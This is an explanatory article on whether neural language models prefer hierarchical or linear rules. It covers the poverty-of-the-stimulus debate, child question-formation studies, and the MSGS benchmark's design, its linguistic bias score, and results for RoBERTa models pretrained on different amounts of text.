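# Hierarchical generalisation in neural language models and the MSGS test suite

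## Rules over structure and rules over word order

Hierarchical generalisation means extending knowledge of a language to new sentences using rules about sentence structure. Words group into phrases, and phrases sit inside larger phrases, but the string of words doesn't mark this grouping. A neural language model, a network that learns from text by predicting words, receives only the string. It may learn rules about phrases, or rules about word positions that give the same answers on everything in its training data. Researchers have built several controlled tests to find out which. One is the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), a suite of sentence-classification tasks that Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Which Features Matter*.

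The usual example is the English yes/no question. To form one, a speaker moves an auxiliary (a helper verb such as "does", "is" or "can") to the front of a statement, so "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?" The statement "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" has two auxiliaries. "Doesn't" is in the relative clause "who doesn't sing", a clause inside the subject that describes the walrus, while "does" is in the main clause. English speakers follow the hierarchical rule, which is to front the main clause's auxiliary, and say "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule is to front the first auxiliary, whatever clause it is in, which produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

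| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does see the newt who doesn't sing. | Does my walrus see the newt who doesn't sing? | Does my walrus see the newt who doesn't sing? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

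The two rules pick different auxiliaries only when another auxiliary comes before the main one. Adding a relative clause does not always create this order. When the clause describes the newt, at the end of the sentence, the main auxiliary still comes first, so both rules pick it. Sentences on which the rules agree are called ambiguous training data, and those on which they disagree are called disambiguating data.

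A learner that has met only ambiguous sentences has no evidence for choosing between the rules. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate the general problem with a made-up word. If someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick", one learner may conclude that "blick" means triangle and another that it means blue object. Any finite set of examples is ambiguous in this way, because changing what a rule does on one sentence outside the set produces a different rule that fits the set just as well. English has no longest sentence, so there are infinitely many such rules. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, list a few for question formation, including "front the last auxiliary" and, less seriously, "front the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number", which also fits the short questions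 they give as sample data.

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to choose one generalisation over others that fit the same training data. A bias may exclude some rules altogether or only rank some above others.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky used yes/no questions to argue that people are born with a bias towards hierarchical rules. Legate and Yang state this argument from the poverty of the stimulus compactly. Yang (a different Yang), Bisazza and colleagues (2026) state it more formally in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*.

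1. A child learning English must settle on one rule for forming questions, out of many that fit simple questions such as "Is the man tall?"
2. The sentences that would rule out the linear rule are absent from what the child hears, or too rare to rely on. Nor do adults reliably tell children which questions are ungrammatical.
3. Children nevertheless arrive at the hierarchical rule, and behave as though they never considered the linear one.
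4. The input cannot explain that choice, so the child must bring a bias to the task.
5. That bias is innate and specific to language.

The last step is a much stronger claim than the one before it. Every learner needs some bias, for the reasons above, but a child could have a general one that happens to favour phrases. The argument also focuses on direct positive evidence, meaning sentences that fit the hierarchical rule and contradict the linear one, but children hear indirect evidence too. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle", the second auxiliary is the plural "do" because it agrees with "walruses", even though the singular "newt" is closer. A child who has worked out agreement has learned something about phrases, and might apply it to questions.

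Much of the evidence about how children form questions comes from *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (Crain and Nakayama, 1987). They tested thirty children aged between three years two months and five years eleven months. One experimenter worked a Jabba the Hutt doll, and the other told the child what to ask it: "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." After three warm-up items, each child got six test sentences, all with a relative clause in the subject, so that the linear rule would give an ungrammatical question every time.

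Of the children's 168 questions, 67 were ungrammatical. The younger half got 62% wrong, compared with 20% for the older half. In 39 of the errors the child produced an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In another 15 the child stopped partway and started again ("Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?"). No child produced the error the linear rule would produce, "Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" The children also got 26 of 28 questions right on a control sentence, "The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking", where fronting the last auxiliary would have failed.

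The extra-auxiliary errors somewhat weaken the impressive result of zero out of 168. All but one of the test sentences had "is" in both clauses. When a child adds "is" at the front and keeps both of the others, nobody can tell which one the child copied, and a copy from the relative clause would be closer to the linear rule than to the hierarchical one. Crain and Nakayama also mention an explanation they credit to Steven Pinker, that children might avoid moving words out of clauses that carry background information. This conversational principle makes the same predictions here as the hierarchical rule. The youngest child had also heard more than three years of English, so the experiment cannot show that the bias existed before that exposure.

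Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, raise a different objection. Simple recurrent networks, an early kind of neural network with no innate grammar, also learn to avoid the linear error from surface patterns in the input. The absence of an error is therefore weak evidence for an inborn rule against it. Children also master these questions later than the argument for an inborn rule tends to imply. In the same researchers' experiments, six- and seven-year-olds got only around 65% of them right.

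### How often children hear a deciding sentence

Chomsky had claimed that a person could go through most of a lifetime without meeting a sentence that separates the two rules. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, searched a corpus of the *Wall Street Journal* for such sentences and found one at the fifteenth question. They counted yes/no questions and also questions with words like "where" and "how", which front an auxiliary too. An adult's question to a two-year-old called Nina, "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", counts because the linear rule would have fronted "was".

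Pullum and Scholz used this to estimate how many questions a child hears that could decide between the two kinds of rule. In the American families with the least talk, a child has heard about 10 million words by the age of three. At four words per utterance, with 30% of utterances being questions, that makes 750,000 questions. Pullum and Scholz estimated that at least 1% of these, or 7,500, would be deciding ones. They add that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, 750 would remain, and that defenders of the argument ought to explain why 750 is too few.

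Legate and Yang replied that newspapers are a poor guide to how people talk to toddlers, and that the one recording of Nina used in the estimate was the richest of 56. All 56 recordings together contained 46,499 sentences, including 20,651 questions. Legate and Yang found 14 deciding sentences among them, none of which was a yes/no question. Recordings of another child, Adam, had 4 in 20,372 sentences. To judge whether this was enough, they compared it with the evidence for another rule that children learn at about the same age, that English sentences need a subject. Children can learn that rule from sentences with a dummy "there" ("there is a cat"), which make up about 1.2% of adult speech to children. Nina's 14 sentences make up 0.03%, one-fortieth of that share. Legate and Yang conclude that children cannot have learned the hierarchical rule from such sentences.

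The two sides' counts are closer than they seem. At Nina's rate of 14 per 20,651 questions, a child who hears 750,000 questions by the age of three hears about 500 deciding ones, which is not far below the pessimistic figure that Pullum and Scholz had already conceded. The two sides disagree about how many are enough. The yardstick settles that only if two quite different facts about English need about the same frequency of evidence, and it leaves out indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues recently put direct positive evidence for question formation at 0.22%, which is higher than Legate and Yang's figures but still well under 1%. More counting is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. An experimenter might do better by controlling everything a learner hears, which is possible with a neural network.

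### Training on ambiguous sentences

Most current language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, the network adjusts its weights to get better at predicting words in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a small, specific task, such as sorting sentences into two classes. Warstadt and colleagues treat the pretrained network as the learner in the second stage. Its inductive bias during fine-tuning comes partly from its design and partly from pretraining, so an inductive bias can be learned. Other experiments skip pretraining and start from random weights, so only the design, the training procedure and the task's data can explain the outcome.

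To test which of two rules a network prefers, the experimenter trains it on ambiguous examples, for which both rules give the right answer. Once the network has learned the task, the experimenter tests it on a generalisation set of held-out disambiguating examples, for which the rules give different answers. The training data gave no direct reason to favour either rule, so the network's outputs on this set show which one it prefers. The experimenter also needs an ordinary test set of new ambiguous examples to check that the network learned the task, because otherwise its outputs on the generalisation set are not evidence of a preference.

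Warstadt and colleagues trace this design to the linguist Colin Wilson. In 2006 he taught adults an invented sound pattern from examples that left its scope open, then observed how far they extended it. For question formation in networks, the starting point is *Transformational Networks* (Frank and Mathis, 2007). Earlier work had tested whether a network trained to predict the next word could pick out well-formed questions. Frank and Mathis had a network turn a statement into a question, which is the operation the two rules describe. Their results were hard to interpret because the networks' behaviour depended heavily on which auxiliaries appeared in the sentence, which neither rule predicts.

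McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, rebuilt the experiment on a larger scale. They generated 120,000 training sentences from a small artificial fragment of English with 66 words. A marker at the end of each input indicated whether the network should repeat the sentence or turn it into a question. The networks trained on questions from sentences with no relative clause or with one on the object, but not from sentences with one on the subject, the only type for which the rules produce different questions. Sentences of that type did appear in training, but only to be repeated. Without the questions from sentences with object relatives, a network could front the last auxiliary, fit all the training data, and still appear to have learned the hierarchical rule when tested on a sentence like the walrus one.

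On ordinary test sentences, five of the six network designs gave exactly the right output over 94% of the time, but on the withheld questions the best design did so only about 13% of the time. In many of the failures, networks dropped words, repeated them or swapped similar ones, which had nothing to do with the choice of rule. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked only at the first word of the output. If the two auxiliaries differ, the first word shows which one the network fronted. First-word accuracy is the share of cases in which the first word is the main clause's auxiliary.

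They trained 100 copies of each design, differing only in their random starting weights, on each of two versions of the language. Only one of the six designs had a strong bias towards fronting the main auxiliary. It combined a gated recurrent unit, a network that processes a sentence word by word and controls what it retains, with attention, a mechanism that gives the output stage access to every step of the input. Without attention, the same unit fronted the first auxiliary nearly every time. Results also varied between copies of the same design. In one case, most copies followed the linear rule, but one followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly.

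One version of the language used the auxiliaries "can", "could", "will" and "would", which never change with the subject. The other used "do", "does" and their negatives, which agree with the subject. All six network designs fronted the main auxiliary more often in the version with agreement. The test included only sentences in which both auxiliaries agreed with the subject, so a network could not identify the main auxiliary by picking the one that matched. The gain came from indirect evidence, which is not included in counts of the sentences that decide between the two rules.

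In 2020, McCoy and colleagues extended the method to more designs and a second rewriting task. That same year, MSGS applied the method to pretrained models, using classification instead of rewriting.

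## How MSGS is built and scored

In an MSGS task, a pretrained model learns from examples to sort sentences into two classes, 1 and 0, and two different rules fit every training example. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which describes a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, gives a simple case. A model that learns to label "The big dog barked" 1 and "A dog barked" 0 may have learned to detect either an adjective or the word "the". Its labels for "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked" show which rule it learned. If it detects adjectives, it labels them 1 and 0 respectively, and if it detects "the", the labels are reversed.

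Warstadt and colleagues built MSGS from four linguistic features and five surface features. Detecting a linguistic feature, such as whether a sentence has an adjective, takes some grammatical analysis, whereas a surface feature, such as whether it contains "the", is visible in the string.

### The nine features

| Type | Feature | Question that decides the label | Example of a 1 | Example of a 0 |
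|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Morphology | Is there an irregular past-tense verb? | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Is there an adjective? | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it a control construction? | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Does the main verb end in "-ing"? | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
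| Surface | Absolute position | Is "the" the first word? | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Length | Are there more than *n* words (here 3)? | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Surface | Lexical content | Is the word "the" present? | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
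| Surface | Orthography | Is the sentence in title case? | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

The syntactic construction feature distinguishes control from raising. "Sue is eager to sleep" is a control construction because Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" is a raising construction because Sue would again do the sleeping, but "likely" describes the whole event and not Sue. The two sentences differ only in the adjective, so a classifier needs information about what kind of word "eager" is to tell them apart.

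Warstadt and colleagues took similar care with the other linguistic features. For morphology, every sentence labelled 0 has a plural present-tense verb such as "meow", which looks the same as the dictionary form. Other verb forms often come with an "-s" or a helper such as "have", which a classifier could spot without knowing anything about the verb. For syntactic category, some sentences labelled 0 end in a noun such as "president", because otherwise a single lowercase word after "was" would always be an adjective.

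The surface features depend only on the words "the" and "a", word position, the number of words, or capitalisation. But RoBERTa, the model that Warstadt and colleagues tested, receives text in pieces that can be smaller than a word, so even counting words is not trivial. The length threshold also varies between tasks, because some linguistic features need longer sentences than others. The generator lengthens sentences by adding a clause such as "If Sue wakes".

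In a 2023 talk, *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt links the choice of features to a remark Chomsky made in 1965. A grammatical rule can move an auxiliary to the left of a noun phrase, however long or complex that phrase is. But Chomsky's theory cannot express a rule that inserts a symbol in the middle of a string of even length, although that operation is very easy to compute. The surface features are also simple to compute but are not the kind of property that grammatical rules use.

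Warstadt and colleagues also considered some linguistic features that they left out of the suite. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, as in "The little girl likes the big dog." They dropped it because only their most heavily pretrained model could learn it, even when nothing else in the training data competed with it. The four linguistic features they kept are therefore ones that the models had some chance of learning, not a random sample of grammar.

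MSGS pairs each of its four linguistic features with each of its five surface features, which gives 20 ambiguous tasks. Each of the nine features also has a control task, in which the labels depend only on that feature. Each ambiguous task has 50,000 sentences and each control task has 30,000, and a model trains on 10,000 of them at a time. A program generates the sentences by filling templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. The sentences can be odd ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes"), but the oddness is unrelated to the nine features, so it should not help or hurt a model that has learned them.

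### One set of eight sentences

The generator produces the sentences for an ambiguous task in sets of eight, called paradigms. Each paradigm has one sentence for every combination of three factors: whether the linguistic feature is present, whether the surface feature is present, and whether the sentence comes from the templates used for training (in-domain) or from a separate group of templates (out-of-domain). Warstadt and colleagues print this full paradigm from the task that pairs syntactic position with lexical content.

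| Use | Linguistic label | Surface label | Templates | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | In-domain | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. |
| Training | 0 | 0 | In-domain | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. |
| Inoculation | 1 | 0 | In-domain | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. |
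| Inoculation | 0 | 1 | In-domain | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. |
| Test | 1 | 0 | Out-of-domain | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. |
| Test | 0 | 1 | Out-of-domain | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. |
| Auxiliary | 1 | 1 | Out-of-domain | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. |
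| Auxiliary | 0 | 0 | Out-of-domain | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. |

Each of these sentences contains exactly one verb ending in "-ing", so the presence of that ending doesn't distinguish them. They differ in whether that verb belongs to the main clause. It does in the first sentence ("weren't hating"), but in the second it belongs to an embedded clause ("was destroying").

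The training pair is ambiguous because the sentence with "-ing" on its main verb also contains "the", and the other sentence has neither. A model could rely entirely on either feature and still classify all such data correctly, as *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022) points out.

The two features conflict in the test pair, so these sentences form the generalisation set. The auxiliary pair uses the same new templates as the test pair, but its features match again. It is used to check whether the model can handle the new templates at all.

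The inoculation pair also separates the two features, but it uses the same templates as the training data. Warstadt and colleagues replace 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences (10, 30 or 100 sentences) with sentences of this kind, labelled according to the linguistic feature. This procedure, called inoculation, comes from earlier work by Nelson Liu and colleagues. It imitates real training data, which usually contain a little evidence against a shortcut.

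Inoculation also allows comparison between models that all follow the surface feature when the data are fully ambiguous. A model that switches to the linguistic feature after 30 inoculating sentences has a stronger linguistic bias than one that needs 100. The pressure to switch is slight, because with 10 inoculating sentences in the training set, a model that keeps following the surface feature still gets 9,990 of its 10,000 training examples right.

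Warstadt and colleagues fine-tune each pretrained model once on each of the 9 control tasks and four times on each of the 20 ambiguous tasks (once without inoculation and once with each of the three amounts of inoculation data). They repeat this at three learning rates, which control how much each example changes the network. This makes 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 fine-tuning runs per pretrained model.

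### Why the test sentences come from new templates

Generated sentences are repetitive, and a network can exploit the repetition. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that classifiers can score perfectly even on arbitrary tasks with random labels, as long as the training and test data come from the same source. If the MSGS test sentences had used the training templates, a model could have succeeded by recognising a template or a key part of one.

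The paradigm above illustrates this danger. The linear rule "answer 1 if the first verb ends in '-ing'" (ignoring auxiliaries) fits the training pair, because the main verb ("hating" or "hated") comes first there. It also gives the linguistic answer on both inoculation sentences. An experimenter who tested only on those templates would wrongly conclude that a model that used this rule had found the main verb. In the new templates, an embedded clause comes before the main verb, so the first verb is "built" or "building", and the rule gets both test sentences wrong.

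When a task depends on knowing particular words, the test data needs new words as well as new templates. Otherwise, a model could pass the morphology task by memorising that "slept" is labelled 1 and "meow" is labelled 0. Warstadt and colleagues therefore divide the verbs into two groups, one for training and one for testing, so that the model has to recognise irregular past-tense verbs that were not in the fine-tuning data. They also divide the adjectives this way, along with words such as "eager" and "likely" that create control and raising constructions. In the talk, Warstadt illustrates the adjective task with "The big dog is yawning" for training and "The dog in the dark forest yawned" for testing, which differ in both the adjective and its position. The "-ing" verbs, however, appear in both groups, because the difficulty in that task is finding the right verb, not recognising its ending.

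The surface features also vary between training and testing. For relative position, most sentences have four determiners (words such as "the", "a" and "some"). "The" can come before "a" in six ways across the four slots, and Warstadt and colleagues use some of these arrangements in training and the others in testing. If the surface feature stayed in the same place while the linguistic feature had to carry over to unfamiliar sentences, the comparison would unfairly favour the surface feature.

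### The linguistic bias score

The linguistic bias score, or LBS, is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers on the test sentences and the linguistic labels of those sentences. To compute it, count four kinds of answer. True positives (TP) are sentences with linguistic label 1 that the model also labels 1, and false negatives (FN) are those it labels 0. Among the sentences with linguistic label 0, true negatives (TN) are those the model labels 0, and false positives (FP) are those it labels 1. Then

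$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Suppose a test set has 500 sentences of each kind, and a model answers as follows.

| | Model answers 1 | Model answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic label 1 | 450 (TP) | 50 (FN) |
| Linguistic label 0 | 150 (FP) | 350 (TN) |

The numerator is 450 × 350 − 150 × 50 = 150,000. The denominator is the square root of 600 × 500 × 500 × 400, or about 244,949. The LBS is therefore about 0.61.

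On the test sentences, the surface label is always the opposite of the linguistic label, so each answer counted as wrong is the one the surface feature would give. In the example, 800 answers agree with the linguistic feature and 200 with the surface feature. Reversing every answer would give a score of −0.61. Scores range from 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic feature to −1 for one that always follows the surface feature.

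The LBS is a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). When the two classes are the same size and the errors fall equally on both, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an LBS of 0.61 means that about 80% of the answers were linguistic, and an LBS of 0 means that half were. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* recommends the measure because a classifier scores high only if it is right about most positives and most negatives. This matters mainly when one class is much larger than the other. Every MSGS paradigm supplies one test sentence of each class, so plain accuracy would have ranked most models in much the same order. The MCC is convenient here mainly because its sign shows the direction of the preference.

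### What a score near zero can mean

A score near 0 shows that the model has no consistent preference between the two features on the test sentences, but it doesn't show why. The model may use the linguistic feature on some sentences and the surface feature on others. It may have adopted some other rule that fits the training data. Or it may have learned one of the two features well enough for the training templates but failed to recognise it in the new ones.

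Control tasks deal with part of this problem. A model's preference between two features means little if it can't detect one of them. In a control task the labels follow a single feature, either linguistic or superficial, and the test sentences again come from new templates. The Matthews correlation here measures how well the model learned that feature. If a pretrained model scores below 0.7 on a control task at some learning rate, Warstadt and colleagues discard its results at that learning rate for every ambiguous task that involves the feature. If errors are spread evenly between the two labels, a score of 0.7 corresponds to getting 85% of the sentences right.

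A model that passes the control task can learn the feature from clear evidence and apply it to new sentences. It may not have learned that feature in the ambiguous task, where it could have used the other feature instead. The sentences in the two tasks also differ slightly, because the generator sometimes realises a feature differently depending on which feature it is paired with. The auxiliary sentences help here because they come from the same templates as the test sentences. A model that relies on either feature, or switches between them, should classify the auxiliary sentences correctly.

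The next table applies five rules to the paradigm above. All five fit the training pair perfectly. Each score is what the rule would get if every sentence in the task were built like the eight in the paradigm.

| Rule for answering 1 | Inoculation pair (familiar templates) | Test pair (the LBS) | Auxiliary pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main verb ends in "-ing" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sentence contains "the" | −1 | −1 | 1 |
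| The main verb ends in "-ing" and the sentence contains "the" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "The" comes before the last noun | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The first verb ends in "-ing" | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Two of these rules have an LBS of 0, for different reasons. A model that requires both features answers 0 to every test sentence because the features never occur together there. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which counts as 0 by convention. This model makes no mistakes on the auxiliary sentences. A model that checks for "the" before the last noun also answers 0 to every test sentence, because the last noun is always "children", preceded by "some". But it also answers 0 to every auxiliary sentence, and the failure shows in its score of 0 on those sentences.

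The auxiliary score does not separate a model that requires both features from one that goes by the main verb on half the sentences and by "the" on the other half. Both would score 0 on the test pair and 1 on the auxiliary pair. The counts behind the scores would differ, since the mixed strategy produces both answers on the test sentences, while the model that requires both features produces only the answer 0.

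The last row is more troubling because its LBS is −1, which is supposed to indicate a surface preference. The model does follow a linear rule, but it does not use "the", the surface feature in the task. Only the auxiliary score of −1 reveals this. The full MSGS data are more varied than one paradigm, since Warstadt and colleagues vary the position of the clauses within each sentence type. Any training sentence whose main verb is not the first verb would count against the model's linear rule. Even so, an extreme LBS can safely be read as a preference between the two intended features only when the auxiliary score is high. Warstadt and colleagues report auxiliary scores and scores on held-out sentences of the inoculation type, but they apply their cut-off only to the control tasks.

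Even a model that passes both controls may detect one feature much more easily than the other. *More Room for Language* (2024), a study of language models that can look up text, reused MSGS and ran each model 20 times on every pair of features it tested. It describes length as the hardest surface feature to detect and morphology as the easiest linguistic one. A high score on the task that pairs them may therefore reflect the difficulty of counting words as much as any preference for grammar. Each score measures a preference between two particular features, and the same model can score near 1 on one task and near −1 on another.

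### Which tasks set structure against word order

Not all the linguistic features in MSGS are hierarchical. Only syntactic position requires a model to work out which clause contains a verb. The morphology tasks need no knowledge of how clauses nest, because an irregular past-tense verb is irregular wherever it appears. Recognising an adjective requires knowledge of parts of speech. The difference between control and raising involves a more abstract relation between the subject and two predicates, but "Sue is eager to sleep" (control) and "Sue is likely to sleep" (raising) have the same nesting, and the distinction depends on the kind of adjective.

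The surface features are also mixed. Absolute and relative position concern word order, length concerns the number of words, lexical content concerns which words appear, and orthography concerns how they are written.

| | Against word order (absolute position, relative position) | Against other surface cues (length, lexical content, orthography) |
|---|---|---|
| Clause nesting (syntactic position) | 2 tasks | 3 tasks |
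| Other grammar (morphology, syntactic category, syntactic construction) | 6 tasks | 9 tasks |

Only two of the 20 tasks directly test syntactic structure against word order. The three others that use syntactic position are still informative because a model that scores 1 on them relied on the form of the main verb when it could have used an obvious cue such as capital letters. The remaining 15 tasks test whether a model prefers grammatical properties to superficial ones. Warstadt and colleagues set out to measure this preference, but a model could rely on adjectives rather than title case without preferring hierarchical rules.

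The difference matters when someone reports a single average for the whole suite. A model that scored 1 on 18 tasks and −1 on the two that set structure against order would average 0.8, which looks like a strong linguistic bias. The BabyLM Challenge's reduced version has one such task out of six, going by the features listed in *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024).

Even those two tasks differ from question formation, where both competing rules are about auxiliaries. In these MSGS tasks, the hierarchical rule is about the form of the main verb, while the linear rule is about the position of "the". A model that scores −1 on syntactic position against relative position has classified sentences by the order of "the" and "a" rather than by the form of the main verb. It might still be able to identify main verbs by structure when a task requires it, and the syntactic position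 control task tests this.

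## Pretraining data and the preference for linguistic features

Warstadt and colleagues used MSGS to measure how much text a model needs before it prefers linguistic features to surface ones. They pretrained RoBERTa, which learns by predicting hidden words in a passage, on samples of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. About three-quarters of the text came from Wikipedia and the rest from self-published books. They trained 25 models on each of the three smaller samples and 10 on the largest. From each group they kept three models of the same size that predicted held-out text best.

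They added a thirteenth model, RoBERTa-base, which Yinhan Liu and colleagues had pretrained on about 30 billion words and released publicly in 2019. Each model was fine-tuned 267 times, for a total of 3,471 runs.

Most models passed the control tasks. All 13 detected the surface features almost perfectly. Models pretrained on more than 1M words were also close to perfect on morphology and syntactic position, so 10M words were enough for a model to tell whether an "-ing" verb belonged to the main clause, even in sentence types that were missing from its fine-tuning data. Syntactic category and syntactic construction required more pretraining data, and models with fewer than 100M words did poorly on both.

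Results on the ambiguous tasks were very different. Without inoculation, the 12 models trained from scratch mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic feature with any regularity. Warstadt sums up its results in the talk as "50/50", so it shows a linguistic preference mainly by comparison with the other 12 models.

### How much evidence changes the rule

Most models switch fairly abruptly from the surface feature to the linguistic one as the share of disambiguating sentences in the fine-tuning data grows. Models with more pretraining switch at a smaller share.

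| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating data at the switch | Sentences out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | No complete switch, even at 1% | More than 100, if ever |
| 10M | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100M | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1B | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30B (RoBERTa-base) | Already partway at 0% | 0 |

These ranges are coarse because Warstadt and colleagues tried only four amounts of disambiguating data. The 10M and 100M models may well differ within the range they share.

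The ranges also come from scores pooled over all 20 tasks, excluding results from models that failed the controls. Models pretrained on fewer than 100M words did badly on two of the four linguistic features, so their pooled scores come largely from the tasks for the other two. This could have distorted the comparison between small and large models, but the same trend appears within individual tasks.

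One of those tasks pairs a morphological feature (whether the sentence contains an irregular past-tense verb) with an orthographic one (whether it is in title case). RoBERTa-base adopted the linguistic feature after 10 disambiguating sentences, while the 100M and 1B models did so reliably only with 100. The 1M models eventually stopped relying on title case but never adopted the verb feature.

### Which surface features win

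Length had little influence when paired with a linguistic feature. Even without inoculation, most models classified sentences by grammar rather than by length. By contrast, models nearly always chose orthography over the linguistic features. In the talk, Warstadt describes both orthography and absolute position as very strong attractions.

Warstadt and colleagues were most struck by their result for lexical content. Although the presence of the word "the" predicted every training label, RoBERTa-base usually used the linguistic feature, such as the form of the main verb. None of the other 12 models did so without inoculation.

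*More Room for Language* provides a partial replication with different models, namely BERT-base (a slightly older relative of RoBERTa) and several new models pretrained on about 400 million words of Wikipedia. The next table gives the LBS for each surface feature, averaged over the four linguistic features. It includes only the new models that had ordinary pretraining, without text retrieval.

| Model | Length | Lexical content | Relative position | Absolute position | Orthography |
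|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110M parameters) | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.95 |
| New model (98M parameters) | 0.68 | −0.63 | −0.30 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| New model (28M parameters) | 0.59 | −0.77 | −0.43 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| New model (9M parameters) | 0.44 | −0.79 | −0.42 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Among the surface features, length again competes least with the linguistic features and orthography competes most. BERT-base differs most from the new models on lexical content, where RoBERTa-base also stood out in 2020.

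BERT-base's overall average of −0.10 suggests little preference either way, but the model mostly relies on grammar rather than length, and almost always on title case rather than grammar. Its average would have been clearly positive if the suite had included two more features like length and none like orthography.

### Syntactic position against word order

The two tasks most relevant to hierarchical rules pair syntactic position with absolute position and with relative position. Warstadt and colleagues and *More Room for Language* both plot the results of individual pairings without listing the numbers. For some of the new models, though, the averages in the table above are enough to work out one of the two scores.

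The lowest possible score is −1, so an average of −1.00 over four pairings means that all four scores, including the one for syntactic position, are at or very near −1. The two smaller new models therefore made almost no use of the form of the main verb when they could rely on whether the sentence began with "the". The largest new model's average of −0.95 means that none of its four scores can be much above −0.8. BERT-base's average of −0.55 is compatible with almost any score on the syntactic position pairing.

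The averages for relative position run from −0.43 to 0.05. They are harder to interpret, because each is consistent with either a positive or a negative score on syntactic position. Across all five surface features, syntactic position averages −0.19 for BERT-base and between −0.57 and −0.64 for the new models. When structure competes with surface cues in MSGS, models of this size therefore usually follow the surface cues, and the smaller ones almost always do when the cue is absolute position.

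The RoBERTa models could find the main verb after pretraining on as few as 10M words, so these scores don't show that they were unable to. Checking one word in a fixed place may be much easier than finding the verb.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues' main claim is that models learn to represent linguistic features long before they learn to prefer them. A model counts as representing a feature if it passes the control task. Models could represent syntactic position after pretraining on 10M words, but needed about 100M for syntactic category and construction. They still showed no general preference for linguistic features at 1B words. The gap is therefore at least a factor of 100 for syntactic position and at least a factor of 10 for the other two features.

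If this is right, most of the text in a large pretraining run helps the model learn which features matter, not how to detect them. Warstadt and colleagues suggest this may explain why neural language models existed for years before pretraining became useful. The first big successes, ELMo and BERT, used roughly as much text as RoBERTa seems to need before a linguistic preference begins to emerge. Warstadt and colleagues also suggest that if a model learns to detect the features early, a better training method might teach the preference with far less data.

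The amounts are large by human standards. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, estimate that a child hears between tens of millions and 100 million words before puberty. The 100M models were thus trained on about as many words as children at the top of that range hear, and they preferred surface features. Warstadt and Bowman argue that a model's failure is weak evidence about children when the model lacks things that children have, such as sights, sounds and people to talk to. The result therefore does not show that children need an innate preference for grammar.

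The controls are also somewhat hard to interpret, because the models saw 10,000 labelled examples before the control test and may have learned part of the feature during fine-tuning. This is unlikely for morphology, because the test verbs were new, but more likely for syntactic position, where only the sentence types changed. Testing a network with no pretraining would have shown how much fine-tuning can achieve by itself, but all 13 models had some.

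A more basic problem is that the control scores are close to the maximum. A model can score near 1 on two features after 10,000 examples even if it needs 50 examples to learn one and 5,000 to learn the other. The controls would not detect this difference, which alone might explain the "preference".

### Is it the amount of text?

The main result depends on RoBERTa-base, which differs from the other 12 models in more than the number of words it was pretrained on. Its pretraining text included news, web pages and stories as well as Wikipedia and books, and its training used much more computation. It is also a single model, so the experiment doesn't test whether another trained with a different random seed would behave the same way. No model was pretrained on an amount of text between 1B and 30B words, so a linguistic preference could begin anywhere in that range.

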